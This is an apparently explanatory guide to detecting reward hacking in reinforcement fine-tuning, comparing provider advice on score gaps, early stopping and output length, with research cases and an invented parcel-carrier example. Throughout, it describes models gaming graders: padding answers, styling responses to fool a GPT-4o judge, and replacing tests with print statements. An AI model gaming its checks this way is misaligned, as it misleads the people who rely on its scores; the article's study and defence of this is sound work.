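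| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every job at a fixed point (50% or 65% of the way) | 100% | 64.5% |

These figures probably overstate how well the rule works. Zhang and colleagues built the simulated jobs so that quality in the exploiting ones peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, which is the pattern their rule looks for. The comparison with a fixed stopping point is more informative. A fixed stopping point catches every exploiting job but also ends most of the healthy ones.

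With a small evaluation, chance alone can also trigger the two-drop rule. If quality stayed the same and each score varied randomly, six checkpoints would include two drops in a row about half the time. The carrier should therefore also check that the total fall is larger than the margin of error, which is about 6 or 7 points with 200 complaints. The fall from 0.69 to 0.64 is within that margin, but the fall to 0.52 is well outside it.

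Marking 200 replies at each of five pauses would take the handlers about 33 hours. A program that checks the compensation amounts could score the replies during the job, so the handlers would only need to mark replies from the two or three best checkpoints at the end.

Researchers have also looked for ways to choose a checkpoint without outside scores. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses information from the training logs, because average rewards and validation sets can mislead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where a panel of strong judges scored the model highest.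 Computing it requires the model's token probabilities, so it is more practical for customers who write their own training loop, as on Tinker, than for those who only see a dashboard.

### Why the chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test set

Choosing the best of six checkpoints favours a lucky score, just as choosing among ten candidate models does. Under that example's assumptions, the top scorer of six equally good checkpoints would land nearly 3 points above the average by chance, so checkpoint 3's score of 0.69 is probably a little too high.

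*SelfOp* (2026), a study of security agents that improve themselves, gives a clear example with a smaller sample. The version with the best validation score got 62.5% on the 40 validation tasks but only about 51% on 80 new ones. Bad luck with the new tasks can't explain the whole drop, because another version scored 56.2% on them. Validating on 20 or 60 tasks instead of 40 would have selected a different version each time.

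The carrier should score checkpoint 3 and the untrained model on the fresh complaints it kept for the final decision, and report that comparison. Checkpoint 3 may still be the best of the six even if it now scores 0.66. The carrier shouldn't test the other checkpoints on the fresh set to find a higher score, because that would turn the fresh set into another selection set.

### When stopping early is a mistake

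Early stopping can prevent real improvement. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench at the last checkpoint, and most of the models in the first puzzle experiment never exploited the tests. Stopping them at step 200 would have reduced their quality without preventing any exploitation. This is a good argument against a fixed limit, but a much weaker one against the pausing procedure, which lets a job continue as long as its independent score keeps rising.

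Stopping early doesn't help if the model learns the exploit before it learns the task. In the earlier example where the odds of the category trick doubled at every step, half of the responses used it by step 10. The model would probably take longer to learn the compensation policy, so the first pause, at step 25, would come too late, and no later checkpoint would be worth keeping. The carrier should pause within the first 10 steps and compare the result with checkpoint 0. If the score never rises above the untrained model's, no checkpoint is worth choosing and the carrier has to fix the grader.

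The order in which a model learns to cheat and to solve the task can depend on details of the exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests they could rewrite. At first the models tried rewriting the tests, but their own solutions failed the new tests, so they earned little reward. They stopped doing this and learned to solve the problems properly. Later they learned to replace the tests with simple print statements, and this exploit took over. Stopping early would have worked well there, but only because the first attempts at cheating had failed.

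A customer who stops early can still seek further gains by repairing the grader and training again from the best checkpoint. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve if a fresh reward model replaced the old one at regular intervals. If the constants stay the same and the distances from each round add up, dividing training into k equal rounds increases the gain by b d ln k. With b = 0.4 and a distance d of 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. That is surely too optimistic for a customer who fixes one loophole between rounds, because the repaired grader keeps most of its old flaws.

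Checkpoint 3 is also a better starting point for the next round than checkpoint 6. If the carrier continued from checkpoint 6 with a corrected string check, most groups might contain only lists of categories, all with the same failing category score, leaving few honest answers to reinforce.

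## Which gap between two scores reveals exploitation

A customer has to compare two scores to decide whether to stop a job or which checkpoint to choose, and providers disagree about which comparison shows that a model is exploiting its grader.

Microsoft warns in its documentation that if the training and validation rewards "diverge significantly", the model might be reward hacking and the grader needs more work. Both rewards come from the customer's training grader.

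Microsoft's fine-tuning skill, a set of instructions for coding agents, has a stricter rule. According to the copy on SkillsMP, reward hacking is "guaranteed" if the training and evaluation graders differ. The symptom is a gap of more than 0.10 between training and validation scores, and the remedy is to grade both identically. Microsoft's current version may differ. A public listing of the skill in Microsoft's own repository includes a reference file on reward hacking, but identical grading isn't among its five summary rules.

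OpenAI's test for a hacked grader, by contrast, needs scores from both the grader and human experts. A customer who followed the skill exactly couldn't run this test, because every score would come from the training grader.

### Changing the prompts and changing the grader

Two scores for the same model can differ because the prompts, the graders, or both are different. The table shows how training affects the score in each combination.

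| | Training grader | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Training reward. Honest learning: rises. Overfitting: rises. Exploitation: rises. | Honest learning: rises. Overfitting: rises. Exploitation: stalls or falls. |
| New prompts | Validation reward. Honest learning: rises. Overfitting: stalls or falls. Exploitation: usually rises. | Independent evaluation. Honest learning: rises. Overfitting: stalls or falls. Exploitation: stalls or falls. |

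Overfitting produces a difference between the rows, and exploitation produces a difference between the columns. The customer should therefore change only one thing at a time and calculate two gaps:

prompt gap = change in training reward − change in validation reward

grader gap = change in validation reward − change in independent score on the same new prompts

Each change runs from the untrained model to the trained one. Suppose the parcel carrier runs two jobs and gets these results:

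| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in training reward | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Change in validation reward | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Change in handlers' pass rate on new complaints | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Prompt gap | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Grader gap | 0.28 | 0.03 |

If the carrier compared only the training reward with the handlers' marks on new complaints, it would see the same gap of 0.34 in both jobs. But the model in job A is probably exploiting the grader, which needs repair, while the model in job B is overfitting and needs more varied complaints or fewer passes through them.

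Microsoft's divergence warning is about the prompt gap, so it mostly detects overfitting. It can also detect exploitation when the flaw affects only the training data. Suppose an old computer system recorded every customs complaint in the training set as "wrongly billed", while the validation complaints have the right labels. The model learns to answer "wrongly billed" to customs complaints, so the training reward rises and the validation reward doesn't. This looks like overfitting, but an overfitted model would get the training complaints right, whereas handlers would reject this model's customs answers even on those. Few customers have people mark training responses, though marking 50 would usually be enough to tell the difference.

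An exploit that works on any prompt leaves little gap between scores on training prompts and new ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three models against judges that gave a score without reasoning first (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). On 1,000 new prompts, most of the models eventually got the maximum score from their training judge, so the validation reward would have looked almost perfect, while a stronger judge's scores for them fell.

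### A rise from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an exploit that carried over to a benchmark the model had never trained on. Su was teaching models to admit when a question has no answer, without making them worse at mathematics or factual questions. Su trained four base models with GRPO, using four reward mixes for each, for 16 runs in total.

For factual questions, the training prompts came from the HotpotQA dataset. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, following a long grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for another benchmark, SimpleQA. Su also had GPT-4o score answers to 150 questions from SimpleQA, which no run used for training.

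Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA and stayed near its starting score for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, and from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA.

The model had not learned the facts. It had learned to present its answers in an elaborate, structured style that made GPT-4o more likely to accept wrong ones. Su worked this out in four steps:

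1. **Look for the reference answer.** At the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 47 of the model's 150 SimpleQA answers. About 40 of those 47 didn't contain the reference answer or its main words.
2. **Repeat the grading.** GPT-4o graded the same answers five more times and accepted between 32% and 34% each time, so random variation wasn't the cause.
3. **Compare the writing.** On HotpotQA, 59% of this model's answers had section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run.
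4. **Change only the style.** GPT-4o rewrote the answers with more structure, under instructions to keep the content, and then graded them again. The other models' scores rose by 7 to 13 points.

The fourth step is weaker evidence than it looks. The exploiting model's SimpleQA score also rose by 10 points, even though, according to Su, its style already suited the judge. A second rewrite, by a stronger model, fits that explanation better, because the exploiting model's scores fell slightly while the others gained 12 to 17 points. But a rewriting model that knows more than Qwen3-4B might also have corrected some facts, a problem the first step doesn't have, and Su doesn't report how many rewritten answers contained the reference.

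The figures from the end of training show which gap mattered. (Su doesn't explain why they are so far below the 95% on the training chart.)

| Questions and measure | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, marked correct by GPT-4o | 24.0% | 50.7% | +26.7 |
| SimpleQA, marked correct by GPT-4o | 5.3% | 31.3% | +26.0 |
| SimpleQA, contains the reference answer | 8.0% | 6.7% | −1.3 |

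With the HotpotQA score as a proxy for the training reward, the prompt gap is 0.7 points and the grader gap is 27.3 points. SimpleQA tested different facts, but GPT-4o graded those answers too, and the same style inflated their scores. No set of new questions could have exposed the exploit while GPT-4o graded the answers this way.

Su became suspicious because the rise in the benchmark score was so large and sudden, and because no other run had one. An exploit that slowly added 10 points might well have passed for real learning, because a gain on a benchmark outside the training data normally counts as evidence of it.

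GPT-4o was a reasonable choice of judge. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training with GPT-4o and the same grading prompt, and warns only that less capable judges may accept overlong wrong answers.

Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks whether the answer means the same as the reference, and has seen no exploitation since. That is encouraging, but only 1 of the 12 runs with the old judge went wrong. At that rate, it would take about 35 more runs with the old judge to have a 95% chance of seeing a second case, and Su doesn't say how many runs there have been with the new one. The new judge also scores both training and evaluation, so it could hide a new exploit in the same way.

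### What Microsoft's gap of 0.24 could mean

The skill's evidence for grading training and evaluation identically is a single experiment. A Python grader scored the training outputs using the abstract syntax tree, an outline of a program's structure, while a language model judged the evaluation outputs. The two scores differed by at least 0.24.

The skill's summary of the experiment doesn't include the task, the scores before training, which grader gave the higher score, or whether both graders scored the same responses. Suppose the structure grader finished at 0.84 and the model judge at 0.60. At least three histories could have produced those scores:

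| What happened | Structure grader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was stricter all along | 0.64 → 0.84 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| The gap opened during training | 0.60 → 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| The model improved mostly in structure | 0.66 → 0.84 | 0.54 → 0.60 |

In the first row, both scores rise by 0.20, so nothing suggests exploitation. The second row shows the pattern that exploitation would produce. The third is harder to interpret, because the model's programs may really have become better formed in a way that counts little toward the judge's score. That is exploitation only if the customer doesn't care about the improvement, and someone would have to read the programs to decide.

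The 0.24 gap is therefore good evidence that the two graders disagreed, but not that the model exploited one of them. If the scores also came from different prompts, overfitting could explain some of the gap.

The 0.10 threshold has similar problems, since it could flag an ordinary job and reveal nothing new about an exploited one. The two rewards in OpenAI's sample log, which comes from an ordinary job, differ by 0.26 at one step. In Su's exploited run, the scores on the two sets of questions rose by almost exactly the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed.

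The word "guaranteed" is wrong. Using a different evaluation grader can't cause exploitation, because that grader's scores never enter the training update. If the customer evaluated with the training grader instead, the gap would shrink or disappear, but the model would be the same.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide a direct counterexample in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as the judges, and used a separate rule-based checker to determine which answers were correct. The training and evaluation graders differed in all 36 main runs, but exploitation took hold in only 12.

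### The best case for identical grading

A more sensible version of Microsoft's rule is that the training grader should measure what the customer wants. If the customer wants programs that solve a problem and the training grader checks only their structure, the model is learning the wrong task, and the customer should move the evaluation's criteria into the training grader.

The skill's other suggested remedy, an endpoint grader, fits this reading because the customer's own scoring program can use the same reference data as the evaluation. Microsoft's April 2026 post also asks for a grader that reflects real task quality as reliably as possible. But spotting the signs of reward hacking listed in that post requires a second way of judging quality. The skill also includes an evaluation script that uses a language model as the judge, so anyone who trained with a code grader and then ran the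 script would break the skill's own rule.

A better training grader helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Scale AI took the rubric criteria for which a model had just begun to get credit and measured the share of those credits that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Scale AI could measure this only because the evaluation used different judges from the training grader.

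But close agreement between the graders isn't enough. One of Liu and colleagues' training judges used rubrics written by the stronger judge, and its scores agreed with that judge's at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models trained against it still exploited it. Su's run is an even clearer case, because training and evaluation used identical grading, as the skill recommends, and this only hid the exploit from the evaluation.

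The training grader and the evaluation should therefore share most of their criteria but use different scorers. The carrier wants one correct category and the right compensation in every reply. Its training grader can check these with code and a grading prompt, while in the evaluation, claims handlers check them against the parcel records. If the two disagree, the carrier knows that one of them made a mistake, because both were checking for the same things.

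The criteria may still be incomplete, as they were in Scale AI's medical run with the strong judge. The evaluation judges in that run preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The carrier's handlers should therefore also say which of two unlabelled replies they would rather send, without using a checklist.

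The carrier can make its evaluation more independent by keeping some criteria out of the training grader. Leaving out an important criterion makes the training worse, but including it gives the model a new opportunity to exploit how the grader measures it. The carrier should usually include an important criterion and have people check it in the evaluation.

When a grader gap opens, scoring the same responses again can reveal the cause. If a stronger judge with the same rubric rejects responses that the training judge accepted, the training judge is at fault. If the stronger judge accepts the responses with the rubric but rejects them without it, the rubric probably needs revision.

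OpenAI's expert test compares the right things, as long as the experts also mark the untrained model's answers. Experts are worth the cost because a second model can share the first one's weakness. When Liu and colleagues trained models against judges that reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's scores rose too. The gap between graders would have been small for one of these models, and only by reading 100 of its outputs did they find that it was manipulating the judge instead of doing the task. The same behaviour also earned high marks from a third judge on a different benchmark.

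### An experiment to settle the disagreement

Nobody seems to have planted a flaw in a grader and reported all four scores. Existing studies do provide most of the method.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows why the experiment needs a control, a model trained the same way without the flaw. When the researchers planted a preference for certain words in the grader, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 44.4. The control scored 47.4, so the flaw had eliminated most of the possible improvement, a loss that doesn't show up in a comparison with the untrained model alone.

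The choice of independent measure matters too, because some benchmarks can miss the exploitation. Planting a preference for answers that praise themselves cut the score on an instruction-following test to 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the control. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares answers in pairs, the exploited model scored higher than the control, 10.5 to 8.5.

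The model must also find the flaw before the run ends. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in 300 steps unless they first mixed examples of the bad answers into a short round of supervised fine-tuning. Even then, it took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. In those runs, an exploit took hold only if it was expected to earn at least 1.9 rewards per step at the start. They estimated this by multiplying the number of responses per step by how often the model produced the bad answer and how often the judge accepted it.

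For the carrier, with 640 responses per step and a string check that always accepts a list of categories, about 0.3% of the starting model's responses would have to contain the list. The threshold may differ for other models, so it would be safer to aim for a higher percentage.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Prepare two graders that differ only in the string check. The flawed one accepts any response that contains the right category, and the repaired one requires an exact match in a separate category field.
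2. Train with each grader on 400 complaints and on only 40, for the same number of steps. The small set should cause overfitting.
3. Repeat each of the four combinations five times with different random seeds, starting from the same model.
4. Before training and every 25 steps, collect responses to the training complaints and to 200 new ones.
5. Score every response with the grader used in that run. Have handlers mark the same responses against the records, without knowing which run they came from.
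6. Score the responses from the flawed runs with the repaired grader as well. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole exists but not after its removal, which gives a label for each response.

If the analysis above is right, the gaps should look like this:

| Grader and training set | Prompt gap | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, 400 complaints | Small | Small |
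| Repaired, 40 complaints | Opens | Small |
| Flawed, 400 complaints | Small | Opens |
| Flawed, 40 complaints | May open | Opens |

The last prompt gap is uncertain because the exploit could hide overfitting. A model that lists every category gets full marks for the category on new complaints, even if it has learned little from the 40 training complaints.

A prompt gap that was large with the flawed grader and 400 complaints but small with the repaired grader would support Microsoft's documentation. The skill's rule predicts exploitation in all 20 runs, because the handlers are a different grader in every run. OpenAI's test predicts a grader gap only where the model exploits the flaw. At the rate Lyu and colleagues saw on hard problems, the model would exploit it in five or six of the ten runs with the flawed grader. The other runs would show how often each gap gives a false alarm.

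## Whether growing output length is a warning sign

A token count is enough to measure output length, while the grader gap requires a second set of scores, often from paid experts. Many practitioners treat growing length as a classic sign that a model is exploiting its grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), for example, includes "verbosity exploitation" among its case studies.

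OpenAI and Microsoft are less concerned about changes in the length of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Both explain that a model may learn to earn the same reward with fewer reasoning tokens, or a higher reward with more. OpenAI adds that the average number of reasoning tokens often changes drastically during training, and Microsoft says it typically rises and falls.

Amazon takes a middle position. In its Bedrock post, AWS warns of verbosity hacking when length explodes as the reward rises, but calls a gradual increase healthy in reasoning tasks. A sudden spike usually means a loop or a failure, and a gradual fall is fine. In AWS's own run on grade-school math, responses shrank from about 625 tokens to about 400 while the reward rose. A summary of the post on AWS News Feed omits the warning and says only that length patterns "indicate learning efficiency".

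### Answer length and reasoning length

Measuring the length of the answer and the reasoning separately resolves part of the disagreement. A grader usually scores only the answer, so a longer answer can earn reward directly, while longer reasoning can earn it only by changing the answer.

| Service | Reasoning length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Average tokens, in training and validation | No chart; the job's event log allows a rough estimate |
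| Microsoft | Average tokens, in training and validation | No metric; customers can count words in the validation responses |
| Amazon Bedrock | Included in one average for the whole response | Included in the same average; the customer's grading function can count the text it receives |

The combined token count can barely change even when answers get much longer. In OpenAI's sample log, nearly all the tokens were reasoning and about 46 were the answer, so doubling the answer length would raise the total by only 1.4%.

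Customers who use a model grader can also detect longer answers from the average length of the grader's prompt, which OpenAI reports. The prompt contains the text to be graded. On the validation set, its instructions and reference answers stay the same from step to step, so if the average grows, the model's answers must be getting longer.

### Graders that pay for longer answers

The link between length and reward became well known through training on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models against reward models on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

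One study sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the models within each band to find out how much of the rise in reward came from length. After this adjustment, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions. The WebGPT and technical-question figures are unreliable because the trained models wrote few answers as short as the original ones. In a WebGPT run with a stronger KL penalty, answer lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain remained.

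The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated human judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a normally trained model. The length-trained model didn't win just by writing more. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time.

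Hosted customers rarely train a reward model, but a rubric can have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or whether something undesirable is absent. During training with the strong judge, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Scale AI calls this evidence correlational because it didn't test whether changing the rubric would stop the growth.

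*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with an ordinary rubric that adds up points for separate criteria. The answers became about four times as long. Their score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but their score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

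The paper calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". When the researchers halved the response limit and trained again, answers were 42% shorter, but the physician score was still only 27.1. The score rose to 34.9 when they kept every criterion word for word but gave points for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. A version with rewritten groups reached 36.8, even though its answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

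A customer who sees answers growing should therefore be wary of penalising length, which AWS suggests doing when necessary. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty on their three datasets, and on two of them the reward did not improve at all. On the third, answers were shorter, but judges liked them less than answers from normal training. A penalty may still suit a customer who just wants short answers, but it won't make the parcel carrier's grader any better at distinguishing relevant compensation rules from irrelevant ones.

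### Longer reasoning and the training formula

Longer reasoning can be a real improvement. A model that learns to check its arithmetic will write more and get more answers right. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, wrote longer and longer responses throughout its training, and many people took this as evidence that it was learning such skills.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that some of this growth may come from the training formula. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, then averages over the response's tokens. Leaving out the clipping terms, each token's weight in the update is

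weight per token = advantage of the response ÷ number of tokens in the response

Suppose a model writes four responses to one problem. Two are right and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. The right responses then have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.0100 |
| Right, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
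| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, long | 400 | −1 | −0.0025 |

The two wrong responses are equally bad, but training discourages each token of the long one only a quarter as strongly. Over many updates, short wrong answers become rare faster than long ones, so the remaining wrong answers get longer. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones, and neither effect depends on a flaw in the grader.

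The remedy is to divide by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum length. With a constant of 400, every token in the table would have a weight of +0.0025 or −0.0025. Liu, Chen and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO, makes this change and also stops dividing by the standard deviation. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, length rose along with the reward under both methods. Under GRPO, it kept rising after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter.

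*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation. It found that models trained with a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when they learned from both right and wrong answers than when they learned only from right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism but argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions from right and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method that uses the probability of a whole response.

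Customers of hosted services can't tell how large the bias is. Even AWS, which says Bedrock uses GRPO, doesn't specify which version of the formula it uses. Switching methods wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it.

The customer can at least check which responses are growing. If the low-scoring responses to a prompt keep getting longer and the high-scoring ones don't, the formula is a likely cause. If the high-scoring ones are growing, the grader may be rewarding length, or the extra reasoning may be helping. For a reasoning model, this check mostly concerns the reasoning, which makes up nearly all of the tokens.

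### Exploits that need less reasoning

Some exploits make the output shorter, so a customer who watches only for growth would miss them. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the judge accepted empty openers, and responses fell to fewer than 30 tokens.

Exploiting a shortcut usually takes less reasoning than solving the task, and *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* introduces a detector based on this. The detector cuts a model's reasoning off at several points, forces an answer each time and records the reward. A model that solves the problem honestly needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, while one that has found a shortcut can get it almost immediately. The detector's score, called TRACE, is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. The detector flags a response as suspicious if its score is higher than the untrained model's average.

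The researchers planted loopholes to test this. In mathematics, they disguised the correct answer as a problem number, or had the checker accept any negative number. In programming, they put a solution in the prompt, or had the checker accept any program containing the word "else". For comparison, they had a language model read the full reasoning for signs of cheating.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model whose prompt contained a planted answer. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

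| Task | TRACE, F1 | Model reading the reasoning, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Programming | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

Reasoning length changed in similar ways in the exploiting and honest models, so a falling count of reasoning tokens didn't distinguish them. The exploiting model needed less reasoning but kept writing about as much. With the negative-number loophole, for example, models often kept their working intact and put a minus sign in front of the result. The main exception was a small programming model that stopped writing any reasoning.

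Most hosted customers couldn't run TRACE, which requires the text of the reasoning and a way to interrupt it. OpenAI and Microsoft customers could try a cruder version by running the base and tuned models at a lower reasoning-effort setting. If the tuned model's reward hardly falls and the base model's falls a lot, the tuned model may have found a shortcut, or it may have become good at the task. Nobody seems to have tested this cruder version.

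Under TRACE, a model that has learned to keep reasoning after it knows the answer will look suspicious even if it isn't exploiting the grader. The method also suits tasks that need long reasoning, and the carrier's task of choosing among four categories probably doesn't need it.

### Testing whether length earns reward

A customer can run three tests of answer length without access to the training process.

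**One check is to correlate reward with length among answers to the same prompt.** The carrier could take 16 replies to each of 100 complaints. It would subtract each complaint's average length and reward from those of its 16 replies, then correlate the differences. Without the subtraction, the correlation can have the wrong sign. If customs complaints need long replies and the model handles them badly, long replies will have low rewards overall, even if the longest reply to each complaint always gets the highest reward.

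Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward for their reward models, although they compared answers within a batch of mixed prompts. Longer replies may be better, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the grader is at fault. The carrier should have its handlers mark two replies to each complaint and calculate the same correlation for their marks. With 200 marked replies, the margin of error is about 0.2. If length has a correlation of 0.6 with the reward and 0.1 with the handlers' marks, the grader rewards length much more than the handlers do.

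**Compare answers of matched length across checkpoints.** This is the 2023 method with wider bands. Suppose the carrier scores 100 replies from the untrained model and 100 from the latest checkpoint:

| Length of reply | Untrained: replies | Untrained: average reward | Tuned: replies | Tuned: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 60 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.52 |
| 100 to 200 words | 30 | 0.65 | 30 | 0.67 |
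| Over 200 words | 10 | 0.80 | 60 | 0.82 |

The average reward rises from 0.575 to 0.745, a gain of 0.17. Within each length band the gain is only 0.02, so about 12% of the improvement remains when length is held constant. The rest came from longer replies. Whether that is exploitation depends on whether customers needed the extra text, so the carrier should add the handlers' marks to the same table. If the handlers pass long replies no more often than short ones, most of the gain came from text that didn't help customers.

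**Pad a correct answer.** This is the best of the three because it changes only the text the carrier wants to test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Padding a good reply doesn't raise its true quality, so any increase in the score comes from bias or noise. Scoring a paraphrase of the same length as the original reply gives a rough estimate of the noise.

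*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran a test like this on 300 medical answers before any training:

| Change to the answer | Average change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | About +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer that lost its key advice and gained one medical term would therefore score about 6 points higher, if the two effects are additive. This is a strong hint about what training will reinforce, and getting it takes only some grader calls.

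The carrier could take 30 correct replies and make three versions of each: a paraphrase, one with the whole compensation policy pasted at the end, and one without the sentence stating what the customer will receive. Pasting in the policy would almost certainly raise the score, because the reply grader scores coverage. After training, the carrier can trim the longest replies and grade them again. If the reward falls and the handlers prefer the shorter versions, the model has been earning reward for text the handlers would rather leave out.

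Added material is sometimes useful. In the same paper, the writing rubric also rewarded material that no criterion had requested, but training with that rubric improved the writing. Judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's pieces in at most 1.4% of comparisons. The carrier should confirm with a handler that its model's additions are useless before it concludes that the grader is wrong to reward them.

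### What a length curve can support

| What the curve shows | What to do next |
|---|---|
| Answers grow as the reward rises | Run the padding test and read the longest replies |
| Reasoning grows as the reward rises | Check independent scores; let the job continue if they rise too |
| Reasoning grows after the reward has levelled off | Compare the lengths of high-scoring and low-scoring responses |
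| Length jumps within a few steps | Look for repeated text and responses cut off at the token limit |
| Length collapses | Read a few responses immediately |
| Length falls slowly as the reward rises | Check independent scores; the model may just be more efficient |

A change in output length shows that the model's behavior has changed and roughly when, which helps a customer decide which checkpoints to compare. It doesn't show whether the responses got better or worse, so it alone doesn't justify stopping a job or rejecting a model.

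A flat length curve is even less informative, because the carrier's model can get full marks for the category on every complaint by adding only three wrong labels, or about four words.

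## What exposed the exploitation in reported training runs

The parcel carrier is invented, and researchers designed most of the experiments above to study exploitation. A few companies have also described running into it while trying to train a better model. In the best-documented case, exploitation occurred even though the customer had tested the grader before training.

### OpenAI's medical example

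OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a worked example for developers. In it, o4-mini reads a question and a short description of a patient, and must reply with exactly one phrase, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI drew 100 training questions and 100 test questions from a public dataset and assumed the reference answers were correct. It then tried three graders.

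The first based 85% of the reward on a measure of shared words and 15% on an exact match. The untrained model averaged about 0.58 on the training questions, and the reward stagnated during training.

This grader had a loophole, though OpenAI reports no exploitation of it. Its similarity measure gives full marks to any answer that contains every word of the reference, no matter how many other words it adds. One of the untrained model's answers inserted the word "linear" into the description of a virus and still scored 0.85, the highest score an inexact answer can get. A run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound.

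For the second grader, OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 a rubric that added up points:

| Feature of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some words in common | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

OpenAI did test this one before training. It graded some of the untrained model's answers, asked its o3 model whether the better answers were getting the higher scores, and revised the prompt until the results agreed. (The guide says that experts should do this job in any real application.)

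The model exploited the grader by padding its one-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, which raised its scores, sometimes by 20 to 30 points. Where the reference answer was just aspirin, the model might recommend chewable aspirin at a particular dose plus nitroglycerin.

Padding answers raised scores because the rubric gives points for each kind of match and deducts nothing for extra text. Suppose the model's best guess is right 60% of the time, and a right guess scores 1.0 and a wrong one scores 0. Single guesses then average 0.60. If a padded answer includes the right phrase 85% of the time, and scores 0.85 when it does because it loses the points for an exact match, padding averages 0.72.

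OpenAI doesn't say at which step it noticed the padding, or exactly how. It quotes padded answers and tells developers to keep inspecting outputs, so somebody presumably read the outputs, perhaps because the scores had jumped. The check with o3 probably missed the grader's flaw because it used answers from the untrained model, which had not yet learned to pad. Adding one deliberately padded answer to the test set might have exposed the flaw.

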